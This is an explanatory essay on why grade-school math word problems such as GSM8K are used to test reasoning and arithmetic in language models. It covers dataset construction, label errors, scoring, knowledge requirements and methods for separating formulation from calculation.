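# Why grade-school math word problems are a useful test of reasoning and arithmetic in language models

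## The claim, and what a grade-school word problem asks of a model

A grade-school math word problem is a short story in ordinary language that ends in a question. Solving it takes basic arithmetic and, at most, early algebra. Researchers use such problems to test language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. The best-known collection is GSM8K, about 8,500 problems with written solutions that the AI company OpenAI released in 2021. Strohmaier, Van Dooren and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Don't Make Sense of Word Problems*, found it in 146 of the 213 studies they reviewed. The argument for using easy problems is that they show a model's general reasoning and arithmetic more cleanly than high-school or college problems do, and that a reader can see what went wrong when the model fails.

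*Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* (Cobbe, Kosaraju et al., 2021) introduced GSM8K with three sample problems. In one, Tina buys three 12-packs of soda for a party of six, including herself. Half of them drink 3 sodas each, two drink 4 each, and one drinks 5. How many sodas are left?

1. Three packs of 12 make 3 × 12 = 36 sodas.
2. Half of six people is 6 ÷ 2 = 3 people, who drink 3 × 3 = 9 sodas.
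3. Two people at 4 sodas each drink 2 × 4 = 8.
4. With the last person's 5, the party drinks 9 + 8 + 5 = 22.
5. That leaves 36 − 22 = 14.

The official answer is 11. The published solution takes the same steps until the fourth, where its writer added the drinks as 5 + 9 + 8 + 3 = 25. Nothing in the story accounts for the final 3. The three groups of drinkers already include all six people, so the right answer is 14.

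The slip helps separate three steps in solving a word problem: reading, formulation, and calculation. A solver first has to read the story and notice, for instance, that Tina is one of the six and not a seventh. The solver then formulates the problem by turning the story into the right sequence of operations, here 36 − (9 + 8 + 5), and finally calculates the answer. The arithmetic in the official solution is correct, since 5 + 9 + 8 + 3 is 25 and 36 − 25 is 11, but the formulation includes an extra term, the 3. Anyone who can add can find the mistake in about a minute, which is a large part of the appeal of such problems.

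### How a language model answers, and how researchers mark it

A language model is a program that continues text. Davis (2023) describes how it works in *Mathematics, word problems, common sense, and artificial intelligence*. The input is a string of tokens w₁, w₂, … wₙ, which are words or pieces of words. From these the model computes the probability of each possible next token, P(wₙ₊₁ | w₁ … wₙ), and picks a likely one. It adds that token to the string and repeats until it produces a token that marks the end. The probabilities depend on adjustable numbers called parameters, and Davis put their count at roughly 10⁹ to 10¹² for models of the time. Training adjusts the parameters until the model's predictions match an enormous body of text as closely as possible. Fine-tuning is further training on text for one task, such as solved word problems.

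Each token depends on the tokens before it, so a mistake early in a solution affects everything after it. Cobbe and colleagues observed that the models of 2021 had no mechanism for correcting their own errors, so they rarely recovered from a mistake. Some newer models review their steps before they answer.

In *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022) named the steps that a model writes before its final answer a chain of thought. In their example, a cafeteria has 23 apples, uses 20 for lunch and buys 6 more. When the prompt contained a similar problem with only its final answer, the model answered 27. When the prompt also showed the steps for solving that similar problem, the model wrote that 23 − 20 = 3 and 3 + 6 = 9, which is correct. Cobbe and colleagues had already found that a fine-tuned model did far worse without written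 steps. Readers can also inspect a chain of thought, which Wei and colleagues called an "interpretable window" on the model's behaviour. They added that a full account of the computation behind an answer remained an open question, so the written steps may not show everything that led to it.

In most studies, a script compares the final number with an answer key, and nobody reads the steps. Epoch AI's *GSM8K* page describes the rule for this dataset as an exact match on a free-form number. Wei, Luan and colleagues (2023) checked a similar script by hand on 200 responses to problems from *CMATH*, a set of 1,700 Chinese elementary-school problems. The script extracted every number that might be the conclusion and marked the response correct if any of them matched the key. Of the responses it marked correct, 96 percent were correct, and it accepted 98 percent of all the correct responses.

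That is good enough for comparing models, but a matching number does not guarantee sound work. Cobbe and colleagues acknowledged that some solutions reach the right answer through flawed reasoning. When the Google team behind the cafeteria example read 50 correct GSM8K answers from one of their models, they found two that were right only by coincidence. The answer key can also be wrong, which is called a label error. If Tina's party were a test question, a model that answered 14 would be marked wrong.

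### How OpenAI built GSM8K

OpenAI first hired freelancers through Upwork, an online marketplace for contract work, to write a thousand problems and solutions, then hired Surge AI, a data-labelling company, to produce the rest. Surge AI's guidelines specified two to eight steps per solution, calculations that a person could do without a calculator (such as 7 × 8 or 36 + 110), and a single whole number as the answer. Having a single whole number as the answer makes it practical to mark solutions with a script.

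People wrote the problems in GSM8K, but some of the stories may have begun as a language model's text. OpenAI offered the writers seed questions generated by GPT-3, its large language model at the time, and the writers could use them unchanged, edit them, or ignore them.

The collection has two parts, one for training and one for testing, so that researchers can fine-tune a model on the first and try it on problems from the second. Cobbe and colleagues gave the sizes as about 7,500 and 1,000. TensorFlow's dataset catalogue has the exact counts, 7,473 and 1,319. Four design principles governed what went in:

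- High quality. OpenAI avoided collecting problems automatically from existing sources, a method prone to error. After the writing was done, workers solved every problem again, never their own, and OpenAI repaired or threw out any problem on which the answers disagreed. A second check on a smaller subset still turned up disagreement on 1.7 percent. Cobbe and colleagues took this as their estimate of how many problems were broken or ambiguous, and warned that subtler errors might be more common. Tina's party suggests that the warning was wise.
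- High diversity. Writers were not to reuse a template, meaning a problem outline whose names and numbers can be replaced to make new problems. OpenAI computed similarity scores between pairs of problems and used them to give the writers feedback. A good score on the test problems means more if those problems are not the training problems with new names.
- Moderate difficulty. The problems had to be hard for the largest models of 2021 without being hopeless. The vast majority need no explicit variable.
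- Solutions in natural language. Writers explained their work in their own words, in place of bare equations. Cobbe and colleagues thought this the most generally useful format and hoped it would shed light on what they called the models' "internal monologues".

The paper's standard was that a bright middle-school student should be able to solve every problem. According to OpenAI's announcement of the work, a small sample of children aged 9 to 12 scored 60 percent on a test from the dataset. So although the concepts are easy and a child can solve any given problem, an ordinary child will not solve all of them.

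### Why OpenAI chose easy mathematics

OpenAI's reasons for choosing grade-school problems in 2021 were mostly practical. Earlier that year, Hendrycks and colleagues had published MATH, a dataset larger and much more complex than GSM8K. Cobbe and colleagues remarked that MATH's difficulty made it hard to measure progress accurately with the models then available.

A toy calculation shows why that happens. Suppose a model gets each step of a solution right with probability p, independently of the others, and earns a mark only if every step is right. It then solves a k-step problem with probability pᵏ. If p improves from 0.7 to 0.8, the score on four-step problems rises from 24 to 41 percent, which is easy to detect. The same improvement raises the score on twenty-step problems from less than a tenth of a percent to about 1 percent, or from roughly one correct answer to eleven on a test of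 a thousand questions. Real errors are not independent, and hard problems differ from easy ones in more than length, but a final-answer score still hides most of the change in per-step accuracy when nearly every answer is wrong.

GSM8K was also hard for the language models of the day. Cobbe and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3 models of several sizes on the training problems and assumed that test scores would follow a log-linear trend, in which every tenfold increase in parameters adds the same number of percentage points. On that assumption, a model would need 10¹⁶ parameters to solve 80 percent of the test problems, about 57,000 times as many as the 175 billion in the largest GPT-3. More training data looked only somewhat more promising, since they judged that the largest model would need at least a hundred times as many problems to reach the same score.

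Cobbe and colleagues called the extrapolation naive, and it applied only to fine-tuning a model and taking a single answer per problem. They used it to argue that relying on larger models alone was too expensive and that the field needed better methods. They proposed training a second model to check the first one's answers. As a forecast, the extrapolation proved inaccurate. GPT-3.5-turbo, a 2023 model, solved 82.6 percent of a 100-problem sample when Strohmaier and colleagues tested it, and according to Davis, the largest models at the start of that year had about 10¹² parameters.

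The dataset was also meant to "diagnose the failures of current models and support research", according to the paper's abstract. OpenAI's announcement called grade-school math "an ideal testbed" for producing correct arguments and recognising incorrect ones, because the problems are conceptually simple, but one subtle mistake ruins a solution.

### Two precedents

Researchers were testing machines on word problems by 1964. Bobrow's MIT doctoral thesis of that year, *Natural Language Input for a Computer Problem Solving System*, described STUDENT, a program that read algebra stories in a restricted form of English, turned them into simultaneous equations, solved them and replied in English. O'Reilly's *STUDENT*, a textbook chapter on the program, gives an example in which Tom runs 45 advertisements and the number of customers he gets is twice the square of 20 percent of that number. Twenty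 percent of 45 is 9, the square of 9 is 81, and STUDENT answered 162. Bobrow chose this kind of problem because equations are a convenient form in which to store the information in a story, methods for solving them were well known, and textbooks supplied plenty of examples for comparing the program with people. Those textbooks were for first-year high-school students, so STUDENT is a precedent for testing machines on word problems, but not on grade-school ones.

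The case for testing programs at grade-school level came from the Aristo project at the Allen Institute for AI in Seattle. Clark (2015), in *Elementary School Science and Math Tests as a Driver for AI*, proposed giving programs exams written for children aged six to eleven. Clark reasoned that programs could handle the language of these exams, but that the questions would still be very difficult. They ranged from simple look-ups to questions that require real understanding of the world. Clark and Etzioni (2016), in *My Computer Is an Honor Student*, extended the proposal to high-school exams and included two story problems that show how much depends on reading. In one, Sara's school won 5 basketball games and lost 3, and the question is how many games it played. In the other, John had 8 balloons and lost 2, and the question is how many he has. Both problems use the word "lost", but the first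 requires addition and the second subtraction.

Clark and Etzioni also addressed an objection that Davis had raised in 2014. Exams written for people test what people find difficult and leave out what everyone finds obvious, but a machine may lack that obvious knowledge. Clark and Etzioni replied that a solver needs this knowledge to reach the answer, even when no question is directly about it. The problem about John's balloons supports their reply, because the solver has to know that a balloon John has lost no longer counts as one of his.

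### The argument in six premises

The CMATH paper, by Wei and colleagues at Xiaomi, compares grade-school mathematics with high-school and college mathematics as a measure of reasoning, which neither Aristo nor the GSM8K paper does. Wei and colleagues wrote that elementary problems are a "more appropriate evaluation" of general-purpose reasoning and arithmetic because the skills involved are more fundamental, and so carry over better to other domains, and because it is easier to understand why a model succeeds or fails. They gave this argument in one paragraph of motivation and did not test it. They could not have tested it with CMATH, which stops at grade six.

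The claim deserves a fuller statement than one paragraph. Spelled out, it needs something like the following premises.

1. Grade-school problems need little specialist knowledge, so a wrong answer seldom means that the model lacked the mathematics.
2. Solving one takes formulation and calculation, and researchers can measure the two apart.
3. Correct answers come from reasoning about the problem and not from recalling it or a close copy of it.
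4. The skills transfer: a model that has them can use them on longer problems and on other tasks.
5. Failures are short, so a person can find the step that went wrong.
6. Models still fail often enough for the failures to be worth studying.

If all six hold, grade-school problems are a useful test of general reasoning and arithmetic, and a cleaner one than harder problems. Some of the six matter more than others. If the third fails, a high score is not evidence of reasoning, even if the other five hold. If the fourth fails, the test may be clean but measure only skill at grade-school word problems.

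"Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems," which introduced GSM8K, states the sixth premise as its principle of moderate difficulty. It comes close to stating the fifth. Cobbe and colleagues wanted to diagnose failures and chose written solutions partly because people can read them, though they never compared short failures with long ones. They stated only half of the first premise, that GSM8K needs only elementary concepts, and concluded that a high score was a reachable goal. The inference from a wrong answer to a fault in reasoning is a reconstruction.

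That first premise also depends on the word "specialist", because grade-school problems remove the need for college algebra but not for common sense. Cobbe and colleagues noted that some of their questions assume background facts such as the number of days in a week. Davis goes further and says that any elementary word problem requires knowledge of mathematics, language, and how the world works. For example, if George gives Harriet a dime, Harriet now has the dime. People use this last kind of knowledge so readily that they don't notice using it.

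The second premise is a reconstruction from later work. Cobbe and colleagues gave their models a calculator, so they evidently regarded arithmetic errors as a separate problem, and they thought the main difficulty was interpreting the question and reasoning through the steps. But they scored only the final answer. Cheng, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLMs Reason Abstractly Over Math Word Problems Without CoT?*, distinguish the skill of turning a question into an expression such as 36 − (9 + 8 + 5) from the skill of evaluating that expression to get 14. A final-answer score measures both skills together.

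The diversity principle only partly rules out recall. It guards against test problems that merely reword training problems, but not against contamination, in which the test questions themselves, or close copies, turn up in a later model's training data. The premise that right answers come from reasoning therefore goes beyond anything claimed in the GSM8K paper. It also overlooks a shortcut that Strohmaier and colleagues describe in schoolchildren, called direct translation, in which the child goes straight from the numbers and keywords to an equation without picturing the situation. The shortcut often works on standard problems, and it is neither recall nor quite what people mean by reasoning. Strohmaier and colleagues hold that language models do much the same, and that a model continuing "three plus two is" does not calculate but has only learned which word usually follows. That conclusion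 is premature, because the fact that a model outputs a probable next word doesn't show how it arrived at the probability, which only experiments can settle.

*CMATH* assumes that skill at grade-school problems transfers to other tasks. OpenAI's announcement expressed a similar idea, but as a hope about future work rather than a claim about what the test measures. It hoped that skill at avoiding and spotting mistakes would matter more as models moved into "more logically complex domains". *Physics of Language Models* (2024) asks whether models trained only on grade-school problems learn just to solve those or develop something more general.

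The premise that models fail often is the only one that can become outdated. It was plainly true in 2021. But on a sample of 100 GSM8K problems, Strohmaier and colleagues measured 98.6 percent accuracy for OpenAI's o3 and 98.0 percent for GPT-5, both released in 2025. The strongest models now make too few errors on the original test for researchers to learn much from them. To get more errors, researchers have to use weaker models or change the problems.

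## How much specialist knowledge each level of mathematics needs

The first premise is that grade-school problems need so little specialist knowledge that a wrong answer seldom means the model lacked the mathematics. An exam that covers several levels of mathematics in the same format is a good way to check this. *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2020) introduced such an exam, usually known as MMLU. Its 57 subjects include elementary, high-school and college mathematics, and every question is multiple choice with four options.

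In the sample question for elementary mathematics, 30 people will play basketball in teams of 5, and the right answer is to divide 30 by 5 to get 6 teams.

In the high-school sample, three lights at a dance start by blinking together. The red light then blinks every two seconds, the yellow every three and the blue every five. The task is to count how many times all three blink together in seven minutes, including the start and the end. They coincide every 2 × 3 × 5 = 30 seconds. Seven minutes is 420 seconds, which contains 420 ÷ 30 = 14 such intervals, and the blink at the start makes 15.

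In the college sample, the solver has to identify which of the given statements about a 2×2 matrix A must be true. The matrix is a square grid of four real numbers with its own rule for multiplication.

- No entry of A² is negative.
- The determinant of A² is not negative.
- If A has two distinct eigenvalues, so does A².

Only the statement about the determinant must be true. The determinant of A² is the square of the determinant of A, which is a real number, so it is never negative. A quarter-turn matrix is a counterexample to the claim about entries, because its square has −1 in two places. A matrix with eigenvalues 1 and −1 is a counterexample to the claim about eigenvalues, because both square to 1.

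High-school mathematics can also be much harder than the dance problem. *Measuring Mathematical Problem Solving With the MATH Dataset* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2021) presents 12,500 problems from high-school competitions. In one example, the equation x² + 2x = i has two complex solutions, and the solver must find the product of their real parts. Adding 1 to both sides gives (x + 1)² = 1 + i. The solver then has to take the square root of a complex number, which is easiest in polar form, and simplify the result with a half-angle identity to reach (1 − √2)/2.

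| Problem | Facts and theorems | Notation |
|---|---|---|
| Basketball teams (elementary) | Division; each player joins one team | None |
| Blinking lights (high school) | Common multiples; 60 seconds in a minute | None |
| Complex equation (high-school competition) | Completing the square; polar form; half-angle identity | i, exponents, square roots |
| Matrix (college) | Matrix multiplication; determinant of a product; eigenvalues of a square | A², plus the terms "determinant" and "eigenvalue" |

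Higher levels require more specialist knowledge, though the level labels are rough. A patient eleven-year-old could solve the lights problem by listing the times. The matrix question needs almost no arithmetic, and someone who knows the terms can answer it in three lines. But even a good reasoner can't start it without knowing what an eigenvalue is.

A solver may also lack a technique rather than a fact. Hendrycks and colleagues note that most MATH problems can't be solved by straightforwardly applying standard school tools, and that people often rely on problem-solving heuristics. They also found that with extra training on school exercises and computer-generated mathematics, a model with 0.1 billion parameters scored about as well as one 130 times larger. This suggests that a MATH score depends partly on how much mathematics a model was trained on, but the evidence is weak because both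 models scored under 6 percent.

### Why a harder test can hide a difference

A simple formula makes the argument precise. Let k be the chance that a model has the knowledge a problem needs, f the chance that it formulates the problem correctly, and c the chance that it calculates correctly. If a right answer requires all three, then

accuracy = k × f × c.

Hypothetical model A reasons well but has gaps in its knowledge, while hypothetical model B was trained on more text but reasons worse. On grade-school problems, both would almost always have the knowledge they need.

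| | k (college) | f | c | College score | Grade-school score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.432 | 0.72 |
| Model B | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.432 | 0.48 |

The two models get the same score on the college test but differ by 24 points on the grade-school test. On the college test, model A lacks the knowledge for 40 percent of the questions and gets 56.8 percent wrong, so missing knowledge is involved in about 70 percent of its mistakes, compared with about 18 percent for model B. A researcher studying reasoning through A's college mistakes would mostly be looking at questions that required mathematics A had never learned.

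The formula assumes that the three chances are independent, and they probably aren't. Text that teaches eigenvalues usually includes worked solutions, so a model with the knowledge is also likely to be better at formulation. The formula also assumes that f and c are the same at both levels. That depends on whether the skill transfers, and it is doubtful when college solutions are longer. Finally, the formula leaves out lucky guesses. On a four-option test like MMLU, guessing on every failed question would raise both college scores to about 0.57.

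Hendrycks and colleagues gave 20 MATH problems to university students, who had an hour and worked by hand. A student who disliked mathematics got 8 right. A three-time gold medallist at the International Mathematical Olympiad got 18, missing two through small arithmetic errors. In the formula, k and f were effectively 1 for the medallist, so even this very hard test measured only c. The other student's score could reflect any mixture of k, f and c.

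On MMLU, GPT-3 scored 35.0 percent in college mathematics but only 29.9 percent in elementary mathematics, the reverse of what one would expect if specialist knowledge had been its main problem. The gap could be chance, because a score of 35 percent on 100 questions, the minimum for an MMLU subject, has a standard error of nearly 5 points, and guessing alone earns 25 percent. But nine of GPT-3's ten worst subjects emphasised mathematics or calculation, so Hendrycks and colleagues suggested that the model had learned facts more readily than procedures. In their example, GPT-3 correctly stated the order of operations, including that parentheses come first, but completed a second prompt, "(1 + 1) × 2 =", with 3, which is the answer if one ignores the parentheses.

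That slip is hard to classify with the formula because it could count as a failure of k or of c. It still supports the premise, because the elementary questions exposed a weakness in basic arithmetic that a college question with hardly any arithmetic, like the one about the matrix, could not have revealed.

### Which school skills models find hard

Grade school covers nine years, so k may not be equally close to 1 throughout. *MathCAMPS* (Mishra, Poesia and colleagues, 2024) tested this against the Common Core, a curriculum that 41 US states use. The curriculum divides mathematics into "standards", each a single skill for a single grade, such as adding and subtracting within 20. *MathCAMPS* covered 44 of the 229 standards from kindergarten to grade 8 and left out those that call for explanations or pictures.

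For each standard, a program generated problems in symbols and solved them. GPT-4 turned the symbols into a question in words, then translated its own question back into symbols without seeing the original. If the two versions had different answers, Mishra and colleagues threw the problem out. They checked 215 of the surviving problems by hand and judged 210 of them faithful. The full set has 4,900 problems, plus follow-up questions. These are the scores by grade, in percent:

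| | K | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (best overall) | 98 | 98 | 98 | 98 | 92 | 88 | 95 | 89 | 64 |
| Average of all models | 87 | 91 | 89 | 87 | 70 | 59 | 78 | 57 | 38 |

Scores mostly fall as the grade rises, but every model listed did better on grade 6 than on grade 5. Fractions are a likely reason, since several of the grade 5 standards involve adding or multiplying them. Some models with similar overall scores also differed widely on fractions. Claude 3 Opus and Claude 3 Sonnet scored 89 and 86 percent overall, but on word problems that involve adding and subtracting fractions, Opus scored 70 percent and Sonnet 34. Two small models, Gemma 7B and phi-2, were one point apart overall. Phi-2 scored 90 percent on comparing fractions and Gemma 19, but on a standard for multi-digit arithmetic, Gemma scored 94 percent and phi-2 22. One model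 was better on every standard in only 23 percent of all possible pairs.

So a total score on grade-school problems can also hide differences, some of which may be in knowledge. Adding 1/3 and 1/4, like the matrix question, requires a procedure that a model either has or lacks. This affects GSM8K, whose solutions consist mainly of basic arithmetic, less than MathCAMPS.

Still, many of the failures in MathCAMPS can't be due to missing knowledge. When a model solved a problem, Mishra and colleagues asked follow-up questions that changed a number or added a step but generally needed the same mathematics. GPT-4o added and subtracted fractions correctly 90 percent of the time, but got the original problem and all its follow-ups right only 61 percent of the time. By the same measures, Phi-2's accuracy on multiplying and dividing fractions fell from 57 to 8 percent. When asked to multiply its answer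 by a third fraction, it tended to start again and multiply all three numerators at once, which rarely worked. A model that has just multiplied two fractions correctly already has the method it needs, so the error must come from following the conversation, formulation or calculation.

Mishra and colleagues also studied the order in which one model, Pythia 12B, learned its skills. They tested copies saved at different points in training on the seven standards where the finished model scored at least 30 percent. After 28,000 training steps, the model was best at a kindergarten skill, adding and subtracting within 5. By 57,000 steps, two first-grade standards, both simple word problems, were also among its best. About midway through training, it began to get good at a sixth-grade skill, working out squares and cubes, although it never reached 30 percent on most of the skills from the grades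 in between. The model therefore followed the school order at first but not later. Part of its early progress was in language, since the earliest copies often just repeated the question. Pythia 12B is a single weak model, and others may learn in a different order.

### The knowledge that nobody notices

Davis raises the main objection to the premise, which is that word problems can depend on everyday knowledge that people use without noticing. He opens his article with two examples.

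In the first problem, George starts with three quarters, a dime and seven pennies, and Harriet starts with four quarters and four pennies. George gives Harriet 31 cents, and she then gives him back half her pennies. The question is how much money George ends up with.

1. George starts with 7 + 10 + 75 = 92 cents.
2. The only way he can make 31 cents is a quarter and six pennies, which leaves him 61 cents.
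3. Harriet now has 4 + 6 = 10 pennies and gives him 5.
4. George ends with 66 cents.

The arithmetic is trivial, but the solver has to know what the coins are worth, that George no longer has what he gives away, and that the six pennies are already Harriet's when she halves her pile.

In the second problem, an open cylinder 8 cm across and 20 cm high holds 200 cubic centimetres of water. Someone sets a solid rock cube, 4 cm on a side, flat on the bottom, and the solver has to find the new height of the water. The cylinder's base has an area of 16π, or about 50.3 square centimetres, so the water alone is just under 4 cm high. The cube adds 64 cubic centimetres. If the water covers the cube, the water's height is 264 ÷ 50.3, or about 5.25 cm. That is more than 4 cm, so the water does cover the cube. The geometry is simple, but the solver also needs to know that rock and water can't occupy the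 same space, and that water keeps its volume when its shape changes.

Davis distinguishes four kinds of knowledge about the world, while admitting that the boundaries are vague:

- Common sense is what everyone past early childhood understands, such as what happens when one person gives another a coin.
- Common knowledge is what all adults in a society know, such as the value of a dime. It varies between cultures, and schools sometimes teach it.
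- Encyclopedic knowledge consists of facts about particular things, such as George Washington's date of birth.
- Expert knowledge is what specialists know and lay people don't.

He sorts problems in a similar way. "Solve x³ − 6x² + 11x − 6 = 0" is a symbolic problem. "Find a prime number p such that p + 36 is a square" is a purely mathematical word problem (13 works). A real-world word problem needs some knowledge outside mathematics. A commonsense word problem needs common sense and perhaps common knowledge, but no encyclopedic or expert knowledge. The coins and the rock are both elementary commonsense word problems, as is nearly everything in GSM8K. One GSM8K problem, in which Beth bakes four batches of two dozen cookies and shares them among 16 people, requires knowing that a dozen is 12.

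Davis observed that commonsense word problems are common in grade-school classes, rarer in introductory college courses and extremely rare in advanced ones. If so, grade-school mathematics requires less specialist knowledge than college mathematics but more knowledge of the everyday world. The matrix question requires no everyday knowledge.

### From Davis's verdict to 2026

Davis judged at the end of 2022, and twice more in 2023, that no AI could reliably solve problems like these. In one of his examples, GPT-4, connected to the calculation service WolframAlpha, answered that two people who each live 10 miles from Lake Michigan could not live 100 miles apart. It failed to account for the lake's size. Another example tested arithmetic rather than knowledge of the world. Davis asked Bing Chat, which ran on GPT-4, how many marbles four children had. It correctly listed 5, 2, 3 and 2 but gave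 the total as 11 instead of 12. The problem is so short that this is clearly a calculation error.

In 2023, Davis and the computer scientist Scott Aaronson gave GPT-4 105 science and mathematics problems at high-school and college level. With a plug-in that let it run code, it got 53 completely right. Davis (2024), in *Testing GPT-4-o1-preview on math and science problems*, gave the same set to OpenAI's o1-preview, which got 90 right. Several of its mistakes still involved things that most people can picture. When asked what an astronaut on the far side of the Moon would see during an eclipse, it gave the same answers as for an astronaut on the near side, even though the Moon blocks the view of the Earth from the far side. It also wrongly said that Joe could not live 1,000 miles from Walden Pond if Beth lived 1,000 miles from Lake Michigan and the two lived 10 miles apart.

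*A set of 20 handcrafted problems* (Davis, 2025) tested three versions of ChatGPT on purely mathematical questions that required almost no knowledge of the world. The best version scored about 83 percent. Davis, who calls himself a notorious AI sceptic and had done his best to confuse the models, credited it with "considerable mastery" at the high-school and early college level. The result is good evidence of mathematical ability at that level, but the test didn't measure what the models know about coins or rocks.

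*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026) tests models on everyday tasks with 544 questions that require no expertise. Kelly and colleagues started from questions that at least one leading model had failed. The five best models answered 96 to 98 percent correctly on a single try. Their scores were lower when they had to answer correctly on every try, but 73 percent of all wrong answers involved visual perception, which written word problems do not test. Only 16 questions cover common sense and everyday physics, so the overall scores are weak evidence of how well models do in that category.

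The formula provides a better check. We can split k into s, the chance of having the specialist knowledge, and w, the chance of having the everyday knowledge. On grade-school problems s is close to 1, so accuracy is about w × f × c. Each of these factors is at most 1, so each must be at least as high as the accuracy. OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 both scored at least 98 percent on a sample of GSM8K, so w is at least 0.98 for those problems, unless the models had seen the answers before. Davis's verdict was fair in 2023, but it no longer describes the best models on problems of this kind.

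### Whether common knowledge is a good enough substitute

Easy problems require everyday knowledge instead of specialist knowledge, and gaps in everyday knowledge can still spoil a comparison. Suppose model A, the better reasoner, has the everyday knowledge for only two-thirds of the grade-school problems, while model B has it for all of them. Model A's score drops from 0.72 to 0.48, the same as B's, and the easy test hides the difference in reasoning just as the college test did. This is a real risk with weaker or older models, and a 2022 study that attributes every wrong answer to bad reasoning probably claims too much. The risk is small with the strongest models, but they also make the fewest mistakes to study.

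Even so, common knowledge is the better kind to depend on, because almost any reader can notice when it is missing. If a model's written steps include a quarter that George has already given away, a reader needs no training to see the mistake. Most readers will not notice a misused theorem about eigenvalues, and those who do may be unable to tell whether the model lacked the theorem or misapplied it. The mistake about the quarter is arguably also a failure of general reasoning, since people ordinarily take that to include keeping track of who has what. Not knowing the value of a dime is a gap in local knowledge, as is not knowing some of the unwritten conventions of school problems, and a test of reasoning should either state such facts or avoid them.

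A wrong answer to a grade-school problem seldom means that the model lacked specialist mathematics, as long as the problem sticks to whole-number arithmetic and avoids topics such as fractions, where some models have real gaps. The model may still have lacked some everyday knowledge, and someone has to read the answer to rule that out.

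## Separating the reasoning from the arithmetic

A kennel keeps three German shepherds, which each eat 5 kilograms of food a day, and two bulldogs, which each eat 3. How much food do the dogs need in a week? The answer is (3 × 5 + 2 × 3) × 7 = 147 kilograms. A 175-billion-parameter model that Cobbe and colleagues had fine-tuned on GSM8K multiplied 5 by 7 to get 35, multiplied 3 by 7 to get 21, and answered 56. Its arithmetic was correct, but it counted only one dog of each breed, which is a formulation error. Bing Chat's wrong total for the four children's marbles was a calculation error. A script marks both answers wrong in the same way, so, as *Multiplication in Multimodal LLMs* (2026) points out, GSM8K's labels "entangle language understanding, planning, and computation".

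The argument for grade-school problems depends on researchers being able to measure formulation and calculation separately. They could read every solution, but that is slow, and it doesn't work when a model gives only a number. Alternatively, they can have a computer do the calculation, ask the model only for the expression, or give the model the expression and ask only for its value.

### Giving the model a calculator

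Cobbe and colleagues found that their larger models made fewer arithmetic mistakes than the smaller ones, but that such mistakes remained common. They therefore trained every model to use a calculator. A program went through the written solutions in the training set and added an annotation to most calculations, which repeats the calculation (say, 4*2=8) inside double angle brackets. The fine-tuned models learned to write these annotations too. During a test, the calculator works like this:

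1. The model writes its solution token by token until it has opened an annotation and written an expression and an equals sign.
2. A Python program evaluates the expression.
3. The program inserts the result in place of whatever the model would have written next.
4. The model carries on from the correct number.

The calculator pushes c towards 1 in the formula accuracy = k × f × c, so most of the remaining errors on easy problems are errors of formulation. The calculator can't correct those. For example, it would leave the extra 3 in the official solution to Tina's party. Because every model had the calculator, the scores don't show how many arithmetic mistakes the models would have made without it.

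In later methods, the model writes a short program and a computer does the whole calculation by running it. The program for Tina's party could be the single line 3*12 - (3*3 + 2*4 + 5). *Sketchpad* (Mohsenvand, 2026) lists PAL and Program of Thoughts among the methods that leave computation to an outside program. In *Spherical Brownian Diffusion for Language Modeling* (2026), the model writes one Python program for each of the 1,319 test problems in GSM8K, and its score is the percentage of programs that return the right number. The score doesn't depend on the model's ability to add, but it can drop if a program crashes, so the method measures both formulation and the ability to write working code.

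A calculator also helps only if the model uses it properly. In *AI-rithmetic*, Bie, Dick and colleagues (2026) gave long addition problems to several models, including a version of Gemini 2.5 Pro that could run code. This version usually wrote a short Python script and did much better than the models that couldn't run code. It still made some mistakes because it didn't use the tool or copied its answer incorrectly.

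Teaching a model to use a tool can also make it worse at working out which calculations a problem needs. Mohsenvand trained a very small model, Qwen3.5-0.8B, to pass calculations to an exact arithmetic routine. On 1,069 GSM8K problems, the trained model solved 49.1 percent, while the original model, doing its own arithmetic, solved 54.9 percent. The trained model did worse both when it used the routine and when it answered directly, so Mohsenvand attributed the loss to multi-step reasoning. Researchers therefore can't assume that the difference between scores with and without a calculator is due to arithmetic alone.

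### Asking for the expression, or only for its value

Cheng and colleagues avoided tools altogether. They put each problem to the models in four versions, shown here with one of their examples in shortened form:

| Version | Question | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| Original | Weng's pay is $12 an hour. How much does she make in 50 minutes? | 10 |
| Calculation only | What is the value of 12 × (50/60)? | 10 |
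| Numerical formulation | The original question, but the model must give the expression | 12 × (50/60) |
| Symbolic formulation | Weng's pay is $x an hour. How much does she make in y minutes? | x × (y/60) |

The original problem requires both reasoning and arithmetic, while each of the other versions requires only one. The symbolic version has the added advantage of giving the model no numbers to calculate with.

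The problems came from GSM8K and SVAMP, a set of single-operation problems. GSM8K has no symbolic versions, so Cheng and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini write them. They then put the original numbers back into each expression, checked the result against the official answer, and reviewed the failures by hand. They tested Llama-3 and Qwen2.5 models with 1 to 32 billion parameters, first telling them to answer directly and then asking them to think step by step.

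Without a chain of thought, the models were better at formulating GSM8K problems than at calculating the answers. This table gives the number of percentage points that each score rose when four of the models wrote out their steps:

| | Llama-3 8B | Qwen2.5 7B | Qwen2.5 14B | Qwen2.5 32B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 64.8 | 68.5 | 58.4 | 59.7 | 62.8 |
| Calculation only | 64.8 | 60.5 | 51.2 | 58.2 | 58.7 |
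| Numerical formulation | 15.8 | 21.6 | 21.6 | 11.6 | 17.6 |
| Symbolic formulation | 11.0 | 13.2 | 1.1 | 1.3 | 6.7 |

The gains alone confirm that calculation was the bottleneck. Qwen2.5 32B gained 58.2 points on calculation, and no score can exceed 100 percent, so it evaluated at most 41.8 percent of the expressions correctly without steps. Yet it wrote the right symbolic expression for 76.8 percent of the problems, also without steps. Llama-3 8B wrote the right expression for 45.7 percent and evaluated at most 35.2 percent correctly. The low scores on the original problems were therefore mostly due to arithmetic, though someone who saw only those scores would probably have blamed the models' reasoning. Cheng and colleagues also examined the models' internal activity and found evidence that formulation comes before calculation.

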